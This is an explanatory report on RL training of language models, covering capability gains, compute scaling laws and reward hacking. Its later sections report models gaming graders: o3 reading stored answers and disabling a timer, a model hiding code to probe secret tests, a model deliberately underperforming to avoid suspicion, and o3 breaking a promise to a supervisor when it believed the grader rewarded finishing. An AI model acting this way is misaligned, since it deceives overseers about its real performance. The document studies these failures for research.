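Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea on four kinds of invented calculation that no model could have memorised. In one, three wheels each show a letter, and the model adds two settings letter by letter, with A as 0, Z as 25 and the count returning to A after Z. Adding A, C, Z to B, B, C therefore gives B, D, B. The other three used journeys along a line, written in code, knitting instructions in which opposite stitches cancel, and turns of a Rubik's Cube. The team trained Qwen, Llama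 and Gemma models for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

A problem counted as impossible for the base model if the model failed all 128 attempts, and as solvable after training if at least one attempt in eight succeeded. Training made 22.6% of the impossible problems solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%. Multiplying a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on the whole chain fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that getting better at individual steps can help a model solve combinations it never practised. But the chains were short and repeated the same kind of operation, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can work out which steps a problem needs.

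Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost much less. Wang and colleagues point out that training maximises the average reward, so a few skills can get worse if the others improve enough.

This calculation simplifies real tasks. A model that detects a mistake can go back and fix it, so one bad step needn't ruin the whole attempt. A model that gets one step wrong may also get similar steps wrong, so its chance of completing the task isn't simply the product of its chances on each step.

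### Which words does training change?

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to recover this gain without further training, by changing the base model's text while the model was writing it.

Training may just make likely solutions more likely. To test this, the team sampled solutions from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so a solution twice as likely as another came up 16 times as often. This raised accuracy on the easier MATH problems by 2 to 4 points but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The sampling method also worked poorly for long solutions, more of which ended without an answer, so the test doesn't completely rule out this explanation.

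Their main experiment ran the base and trained models side by side. When both models ranked the same next token as most likely, the program sampled from the base model's probabilities. When their top tokens differed, it used the trained model's top token. They differed for only about 4% of tokens, but these substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

| How the solution was written | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
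|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's favourite token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the first word alone recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the gain came from later choices, and these involved more than stopping to reflect. In the successful solutions that the team examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. A rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas made the base model much worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

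These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent meant around 250 borrowed choices in each. Every choice also affected what the base model wrote next, and the solutions came out nearly twice as long as its usual ones. The base model could carry out most of a good solution but was bad at choosing the next step at certain points. This weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. On the only two problems they checked, they found that the base model gives high average probability to the tokens in a trained model's solutions, and they took this as evidence that the base model could have written them. But an average over thousands of tokens can stay high even if a few decisive tokens were unlikely.

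The experiment also suggests another way to interpret the pass@k results. At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination of the two 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The trained model tends to repeat itself, with only about three different openings in 16 attempts, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. The combination kept more of the base model's variety. A model that has learned useful things may therefore have a low pass@256 partly because its attempts are repetitive. Zhang and colleagues say that none of this proves that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

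*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a study of the model's internal workings, also found a limited change. It concludes that training alters the final probabilities of the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

### Depth without breadth?

Training may create a new ability in one subject without helping in any other. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord conjectures that training on outcomes makes a system much better at the tasks it covers but improves little else. In one of his examples, DeepMind hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would learn the next one faster, but learning one game usually interfered with learning another.

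Pretraining differs from outcome training because its text covers thousands of subjects that the developers never think about. Early GPT models surprised their makers with abilities that nobody had tested for. Ord suspects that such surprises will become rarer because each reward carries little information, and that a better benchmark score will therefore be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities. He presents this as a hypothesis.

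The experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly test this question. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, and separately fine-tuned the same models on 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. They tested all of them on 18 benchmarks, five of which appear below.

| Benchmark | Qwen before training | Qwen after RL | Qwen after fine-tuning | Gemma before training | Gemma after RL |
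|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training Qwen on mathematics alone made it better at programming and planning, which goes against a strong form of Ord's conjecture. But it also made Qwen worse at using tools and following instructions. Gemma, trained on the same problems, changed in the opposite direction on two of these benchmarks, so success in mathematics was a poor predictor of changes in other skills.

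The narrowness seems more likely to come from training only on mathematics, as both methods did, than from the few bits of information in each attempt's reward. The worked solutions contained far more information than the rewards, yet fine-tuning on them did much more damage outside mathematics. When the team added 5,000 programming problems to the RL training, Qwen's planning score rose further, to 72.1, and its AIME score to 46.2.

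Some of the losses probably reflect changed habits rather than lost knowledge. In one test, the model had to request five facts about axolotls from a software tool. The base model made one correct request. The trained model made the same request but then invented further exchanges with the tool, so the benchmark marked it wrong.

Conversely, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy for its training tasks but fall back on a more fragile one outside them.

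#### Does the model use new methods?

Cheng and colleagues also measured how many problems their models could solve in up to 1,024 attempts. Coverage fell on some benchmarks and rose on others:

| Benchmark | Qwen before training, pass@1024 | After RL on mathematics | After RL on mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
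| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| BoxNet (a planning puzzle) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Each AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of 6.7 points is just two problems. The BoxNet result is much larger, and it fits Nguyen and colleagues' account because the base model solved these puzzles in only 3.8% of attempts.

To see whether the methods had changed, the team had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by their main idea. Each model supplied 16 solutions per question. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 programs used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list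 and is much faster.

Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the base model never uses a method. If it used binary search 5% of the time, it would still have a 44% chance of not using it in any of 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that coverage at a given k can rise when training only makes rare but valid methods more common, so a higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model has learned a new method.

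### What would count as new?

A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, any base model would eventually write every correct proof, and so would a program that picks tokens at random. By that standard, training can never add an ability, so a useful definition of a new ability has to limit the number of attempts.

The limit on attempts can decide whether an ability counts as new. Wang and colleagues describe a five-step problem on which a model gets each step right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. With 128 attempts, it has a 73% chance of failing every time, so the problem would count as impossible by their standard. With the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed on the AIME, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If training then raises each step to 70%, the success rate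 becomes 17%. From the same numbers, Wang's team could call this a new ability and Yue's team could call it better use of an old one.

The difference between 0.24% and 17% matters to someone using the model, whether it is called a new ability or a more reliable existing one. A high pass@k also helps only if someone or something can recognise the right attempt. A verifier can pick one correct program out of a thousand, but a person who asks for medical advice a thousand times can't tell which answer to trust.

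Other disagreements are factual, and further experiments could settle them. One is whether long training on hard problems keeps extending what a model can solve in a fixed number of attempts, or mostly replaces old abilities with new ones. Another is how the answer depends on the model's size. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds real ability in a model with 7 billion weights but mainly makes sampling more efficient in one with 32 billion. Its evidence is that RLVR's advantage over fine-tuning is smaller in the larger model, which could also mean that fine-tuning works better there. None of the pass@k comparisons in this section used a model with more than 32 billion weights, about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

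## How do results grow with the computing power spent?

A long training run is expensive, so developers want to predict its result before paying for it. They can do this with a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to cheaper runs. The usual formula for pretraining is L(C) = E + K/C^b, in which the error, L, falls towards a floor, E, as computing power, C, grows. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their self-play experiments.

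RL results are usually reported as a pass rate, which can't exceed 100% and often levels off well below that. Flipping the sign of the compute term in the pretraining formula gives R = A − D/C^B, where R is the pass rate, C is compute and A is the ceiling. But this formula predicts pass rates below zero when C is small, and it is unreliable even in the middle of a run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to the first half of a long run, and it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the prediction to 74%, but the real curve levelled off near 65%.

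### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues use a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as computing power grows without limit.
- C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the rise is.

The fit to the longest run gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 chip-hours. If the model starts with a pass rate of 25%, it can gain at most 39.5 points. After 50,000 chip-hours, (10,909/50,000)^1.70 is about 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of that gain. Its pass rate is then 0.25 + 0.93 × 0.395, or about 62%.

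| Chip-hours | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 33.3% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 44.8% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 61.7% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.6% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 64.5% |

Doubling the run from 50,000 to 100,000 chip-hours adds two points, and making it ten times longer again adds less than one.

The whole study used more than 400,000 chip-hours. The longest run used 100,000 of them to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, updating it 7,400 times. To measure progress, the team set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection and had the model attempt each one 16 times. A curve fitted to the results from the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results for the rest of the run.

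#### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling applies only to one model trained in one way on one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues changed these conditions and fitted new curves:

| Version | Ceiling | Chip-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, 8 billion weights | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
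| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16, same batch size | 59.5% | 2,936 |
| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Three runs of the standard method gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so the team treats differences under two points as noise. Longer attempts and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed the early part of the run, so a developer who compared only short runs would have picked the option with the lower ceiling. The larger model overtook the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the RL computing power, which suggests that starting with a better model can greatly reduce the RL needed.

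In early experiments, computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61%. CISPO, a method that keeps learning from tokens whose probability has shifted past GRPO's limit but restricts their weight, raised the ceiling too. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly affected speed. Having the model generate attempts continuously, instead of waiting for each update to finish, let it reach a similar ceiling much sooner.

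This division between ceiling and speed depended on the rest of the method. The team combined the best choices, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Nearly every version reached about the same ceiling, even those without the extra precision or CISPO. A fix that greatly helps a weak method may therefore add little to a strong one, though the extra precision did help again with the larger model.

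### Straight lines, and how far to trust them

On a chart with a logarithmic scale for computing power, the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. Many researchers therefore fit the simpler formula

R(C) = R_ref + k log₁₀(C/C_ref),

in which every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same k points to R_ref, the pass rate at some reference amount C_ref. This log-linear law can't hold forever. In the worked example, a straight line through the midpoint rises by about 39 points per tenfold increase. It predicts a pass rate of 82% at 100,000 chip-hours, where the S-curve gives 64%.

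Cheng and colleagues tested both formulas on the Qwen models from the previous section. They fitted each formula to the first 200 updates, where the two often looked nearly the same, and then continued training to 350 updates, almost twice the computing power. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. The team also proved, for a simplified model of training, that either formula is a good approximation over a limited range. A close fit to early data is therefore weak evidence about where the improvement will end.

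Companies have also reported log-linear growth. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows it in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, along with smooth improvement on tasks the model hadn't seen. Meta's chart plots results against training steps, an imperfect measure of computing power because a step takes more computation when attempts are longer. The rise in pass@16 differs from Yue and colleagues' finding that gains faded as the number of attempts grew. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for MAI-Thinking-1 to sustain "log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps".

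#### The slope depends on pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pretraining affects the line. They used chess because repeating pretraining and post-training many times with large language models would cost too much. They pretrained small networks on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out sequences of moves, then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A network earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

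Networks with a lower pretraining error did better after the same amount of RL, with a correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Networks that had seen more games in pretraining also gained more points from each tenfold increase in RL. A language model with a billion weights, trained on mathematical text, showed the same two patterns. Better pretraining therefore raises both the starting point for RL and the return on scaling it up. These results cover only the range before performance levelled off, and the gains from each tenfold increase shrank on easy puzzles that the networks had nearly mastered.

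### Why one law may not fit every environment

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for scaling laws outside language models. They trained networks from random weights on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, both of which generate new levels automatically.

Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, because a game's designer can attach large or small rewards to different achievements. The team therefore turned the scores into Elo ratings. They had every trained network play the same 1,024 levels and, for each pair of networks, counted the higher score on a level as a win. The ratings rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. The team fitted the lines to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and tested them on larger ones:

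| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold increase | 241 | 224 |
| Predicted and actual rating, 10 times the largest fitted run | 1,152 and 1,111 | 2,043 and 2,088 |
| Predicted and actual rating, 100 times the largest fitted run | 1,393 and 1,312 | 2,267 and 2,186 |

A gain of 241 points means the new network beats the old one on about 80% of levels. At 100 times the computing power, both predictions were about 80 points too high, an error of about 11 percentage points in the expected win rate. The largest Craftax run scored 54.0%. The previous best published result was 20.6%, but the new run used over 30 times as much experience.

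The team fitted similar laws for the size of the network. The best size, measured by the computation needed per frame, grew roughly as C^0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best network is therefore about 2.8 times as large and trains on about 3.6 times as many frames.

In Craftax, however, this overall trend included a reversal. The larger of two networks was better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the design of the first level caused this. Fighting enemies there earns rewards, but the door to the next level is open from the start. Networks first learned to fight, then to reach the door, and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another doesn't need a larger network, so the smaller one benefited from training on more frames with the same computing power.

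They connect this to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Because this depends on how each game arranges its rewards, they argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. They tried only one learning algorithm, and another might avoid the problem. But developers now train language models on many kinds of task at once, and the rewards from those tasks could interfere in the same way.

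### Ten thousand times the training

A reasoning model can improve by training with more RL or by writing more tokens before it answers. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME, one for each method. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares them. Using 100 times as many tokens raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord judged the RL line to be half as steep. Because the charts use a logarithmic scale, the same gain would then take twice as many tenfold increases in RL, so matching the effect of 100 times as many tokens would take 10,000 times as much RL.

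A later OpenAI chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% between o1 and its successor o3, as RL compute grew 10,000 times. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, Ord's two pairs of figures imply that going from 20% to 80% takes roughly 4,300 or 7,400 times as much RL compute, so 10,000 is best treated as a round number for that increase.

Ord also estimates that it would take about a million times more RL to match one of the early jumps between GPT models, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining. He got this figure by multiplying several rough ratios, so it is much less certain.

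The small amount of information in each reward doesn't explain the shallow slope by itself. If RL needed 10,000 times more computing power than another method at every level of accuracy, its line would lie further to the right but be just as steep. The line becomes shallower if each attempt takes more computing power as training goes on, as happened with R1-Zero. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Total computing power then grows with the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times the computing power allows only ten times as many attempts, which could halve the slope.

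Companies could nevertheless scale up RL at first with little extra computing power, because they had been using so little for it. If RL uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected companies to reach this point soon, leaving longer thinking as the main way to get better results from more computing power. But longer thinking takes extra computing power every time someone uses the model, whereas training takes it only once.

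#### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, adding thinking often costs less than adding RL. But it points out that RL also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before.

Its main objection is that the evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin, because Ord read slopes from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 version of the article, partly addresses this with a labelled copy of the o1 chart that confirms the hundredfold range. But the points are still few, and they come from one company's models on one kind of mathematics contest.

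Epoch AI also argues that the slope isn't fixed. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, but if a better method doubled the slope of Ord's line, the 10,000-fold increase in compute would shrink to 100-fold, the same as for thinking. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

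Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell only by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five a year. The trend may overstate progress, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

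The fall in prices is compatible with Ord's claim about the newest abilities, which can still be expensive when they first appear but don't stay expensive. The objection about slopes matters more for the pace of progress, because Ord's forecast assumes that future RL will be about as inefficient as OpenAI's early runs.

### How much do companies spend on RL?

How soon RL becomes expensive to scale up depends on how much computing power a company already uses for it, which Ord notes companies rarely disclose. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the computing power used for its pretraining. Increasing that RL tenfold would raise the combined total for pretraining and RL by about a third. They also report that OpenAI increased RL more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

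The highest figure for a leading laboratory comes from xAI. Ord reads a chart in its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 as showing about as much computing power for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, he guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but not quite there.

Later reports suggest that the computing power used for RL has grown, but most don't give its share of the total. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, described the amount used for RL as generally small next to pretraining. Seven months later, the firm's Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling up computing power for RL. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more computing power on RL for its programming model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. The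 same post says that frontier laboratories in general now do this, but one specialised model is poor evidence for that.

The best share of computing power to spend on RL may also depend on the total. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share rose with total computing power. For success on a single attempt, their fitted law gives a best share of about 20% of the total for a network with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. For success within 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of the same computing power.

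Published shares are also hard to compare because they depend on the unit. Shen and colleagues point out that the same number of arithmetic operations can take very different amounts of time in pretraining and in RL, so a share of operations can differ from a share of chip-hours. Shares of a final training run also leave out most of what developers spend on computing power for research and development. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for only a small part of that spending at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

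## What happens when the measure differs from the goal?

Using more computing power for RL raises the score that a verifier gives. This brings the developer closer to the goal only if a higher score corresponds to progress towards it. The policy gradient doesn't ensure that, because its formula contains the reward and the probability of the attempt but not the designer's intention. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games with a known right answer. Before RL, the models hedged between a familiar rule and new evidence against it. RL made them decisive, "in whichever direction the reward favours".

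In the best-known case, OpenAI researchers trained an agent in 2016 to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It did not need to finish the course to score about 20% more on average than human players.

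*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) cites a strict 2022 definition of reward hacking, which requires that raising the measured reward lowers the true one. Circling the lagoon meets even this definition, because every lap took time away from the race.

Language models do the same with code. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster version of a small program. The scoring software had already computed the right answer to compare with o3's. o3's code searched the running software for this answer and returned it. It also switched off a setting that the timer needed to measure speed correctly. The result looked correct and very fast, but o3 hadn't found a faster method.

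### A checker that is wrong 2% of the time

Some mistakes by a checker do little harm. Suppose it accepts wrong solutions with probability e and rejects correct ones with probability f, whatever the solution looks like. A model that solves a problem with probability p then earns an average reward of

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − e − f)p.

The gradient points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker, but it is only (1 − e − f) times as large. With e = 2% and f = 20%, it is 78% as large.

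Real checkers make mistakes on particular kinds of solution, and a model can learn to produce those solutions. Suppose a model makes 71 attempts at a set of programming problems. In 70 of them it tries to solve the problem, and it succeeds in 21 (30%). In the other attempt, it writes a program that finds the expected outputs in a file and prints them. The checker rejects the 49 failed attempts but accepts this shortcut. It has accepted only one of 50 wrong solutions (2%), but the shortcut passes every time, compared with 30% for attempts to solve the problem.

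Now suppose the developer uses expert iteration, training the model on its accepted attempts until shortcuts are as common in its new attempts as in the accepted ones. One of the 22 accepted attempts is a shortcut, so the share of shortcuts rises from 1 in 71 to 1 in 22. Each round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

| Rounds of training | Shortcuts among attempts | Measured pass rate | Problems really solved |
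|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 31.0% | 29.6% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 39.6% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 63.8% | 74.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 95.1% | 96.6% | 1.5% |

After six rounds, the checker accepts 97% of the wrong solutions it receives. The checker hasn't changed, but the model now writes mostly the kind of wrong solution that the checker misses. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the error rate during training.

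The example assumes that the honest method stays at 30%, but real training would improve it too. If it reached 100% early enough, the shortcut would lose its advantage. Shortcuts therefore have the largest advantage on hard problems. If the honest method succeeds only 1% of the time, a trick that works one time in 20 is a better strategy. The repaired checker would then have to catch over 99% of shortcuts before the honest method earned more reward, compared with just over 70% in the example.

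A shortcut has to occur before training can reinforce it, but it can be very rare. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a rare action had an even chance of taking over once it could be expected to win in about 35 groups of attempts. Their models had at most 85 million weights, and the threshold depended on the training settings. They studied correct actions, but GRPO reinforces a successful trick in the same way as a successful solution. If the same count held for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, a trick that appeared once in about 150,000 attempts would have had an even chance of spreading.

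Developers may be able to predict whether training will make a behaviour more or less common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures how far a behaviour's average reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The logarithm of the behaviour's odds changes in proportion to this advantage. In the example, the shortcut's advantage starts at about +1.5. If a better checker caught nine shortcuts in ten, the advantage would be about −0.4 and the shortcut would slowly disappear. After fitting one constant to a single run, the team predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. Measurements made before RL began also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards.

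#### When the average hides the harm

A checker can score every attempt correctly and still train the wrong behaviour, because RL maximises the average score. Suppose an agent can act on a request at once or check first whether it is safe. Acting at once scores 1 if the situation is safe and 0 if it is risky. Checking first takes extra steps and scores 0.85 either way. If one situation in ten is risky, acting at once averages 0.9, so training removes the checks. If acting at once in a risky situation scored −1 instead of 0, its average would fall to 0.8 and training would favour checking.

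*TAP* (2026) describes this pattern in three benchmarks, where risky situations made up around 10% of episodes. In all three, acting directly earned a higher average reward than checking first, even though the agent had acted directly in every harmful episode. Untrained agents sometimes checked first, but these checks became less common during GRPO training and the agents became less safe.

### How often do models cheat?

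Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the task. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research engineering tasks and in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could see the scoring code in the first set. In 2026, METR tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

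Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, report even higher rates for two versions of o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the software that assigns the score, 39 to 42% of attempts ended in an action aimed at the grader. These tests are meant to tempt a model, so the figures don't estimate how often it would cheat in ordinary work.

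Some cheating also goes uncounted. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also examined Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

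Several remedies help, but they fix different problems. Changing the reward can stop a particular trick from increasing it, as in the Beam experiments. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the trick is allowed, which aims to stop it from learning to defy its instructions in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a one-line change of this kind reduced other misaligned behaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated in over 99% of attempts. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial remedy because later work found that it can still have unwanted effects.

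### Do models learn to seek reward itself?

A model can cheat without any idea of what a reward is. It may just have a habit that training reinforced, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

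Such examples are hard to find by watching a model at work, because a reward-seeker does what the developer wants whenever the grader rewards that behaviour. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else is also unreliable, since a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through training. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbook pages, that treated the belief as established fact.

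In one version of the experiment, the documents said that the grader preferred one way of building a list in Python and that users preferred another. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. For a coding style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

(rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't).

A model that follows the grader scores above zero, one that follows users scores below zero, and one that ignores both scores about zero. The two groups' preferences must conflict, because in early trials, when the team taught models only one group's preference, the models acted as if everyone else shared it. To test the finished method, the team trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model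 was trained to please.

With o3, the preference for the grader's style tended to grow during RL, while preferences between the other groups changed little. The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
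|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early version when it believed the grader would reward honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look better. This also makes reward-seeking hard to remove, because penalising a lie may teach the model only that this grader penalises lies.

The result is limited because the versions tested had received no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied from task to task. Learning to cheat did make another model, gpt-oss-120b, much more sensitive to the grader, raising its average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. A similar experiment with Kimi K2.5 had a much smaller effect, though that model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the main finding with Olmo 3, an open model with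 published versions from before and after RLVR, but found no such effect. The difference could be due to something about o3's training, or Olmo 3 may have had too little RL for the habit to develop.

#### Why varied training might encourage it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why a trait becomes more or less common during RL. It quantifies the training pressures behind such changes so that researchers can test competing explanations. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, offers the hypothesis that one such trait, reward-seeking, becomes more likely as training becomes more varied.

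Suppose a developer can run a million attempts. If all of them use one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to a million times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 1,000 times. But the habit of working out what the grader checks and doing that could still be useful in all million attempts.

The toy model divides attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on local skills, and lets learning in one environment carry over to similar ones. The less often an AI reasons about reward at the start, the more environments it takes for that reasoning to become dominant, but with enough variety it eventually does. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills. The toy model also treats the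 two kinds of skill as separate, so improving the local skills doesn't help attempts that reason about reward.

A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should likewise strengthen honest skills that generalise, such as checking one's work or reading instructions carefully. Reasoning about the grader has an advantage over these skills only where it earns reward that they don't, which faulty checkers make possible.

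### The cost of keeping a checker honest

Reward hacking makes progress look faster than it is. In the worked example, a developer who saw only the pass rate would report a rise from 31% to 97% while the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Real cases are usually milder, and tests that the model hasn't trained against will reveal much of the difference between its measured and actual ability. But a benchmark that uses the same kind of checker as training may have the same gaps.

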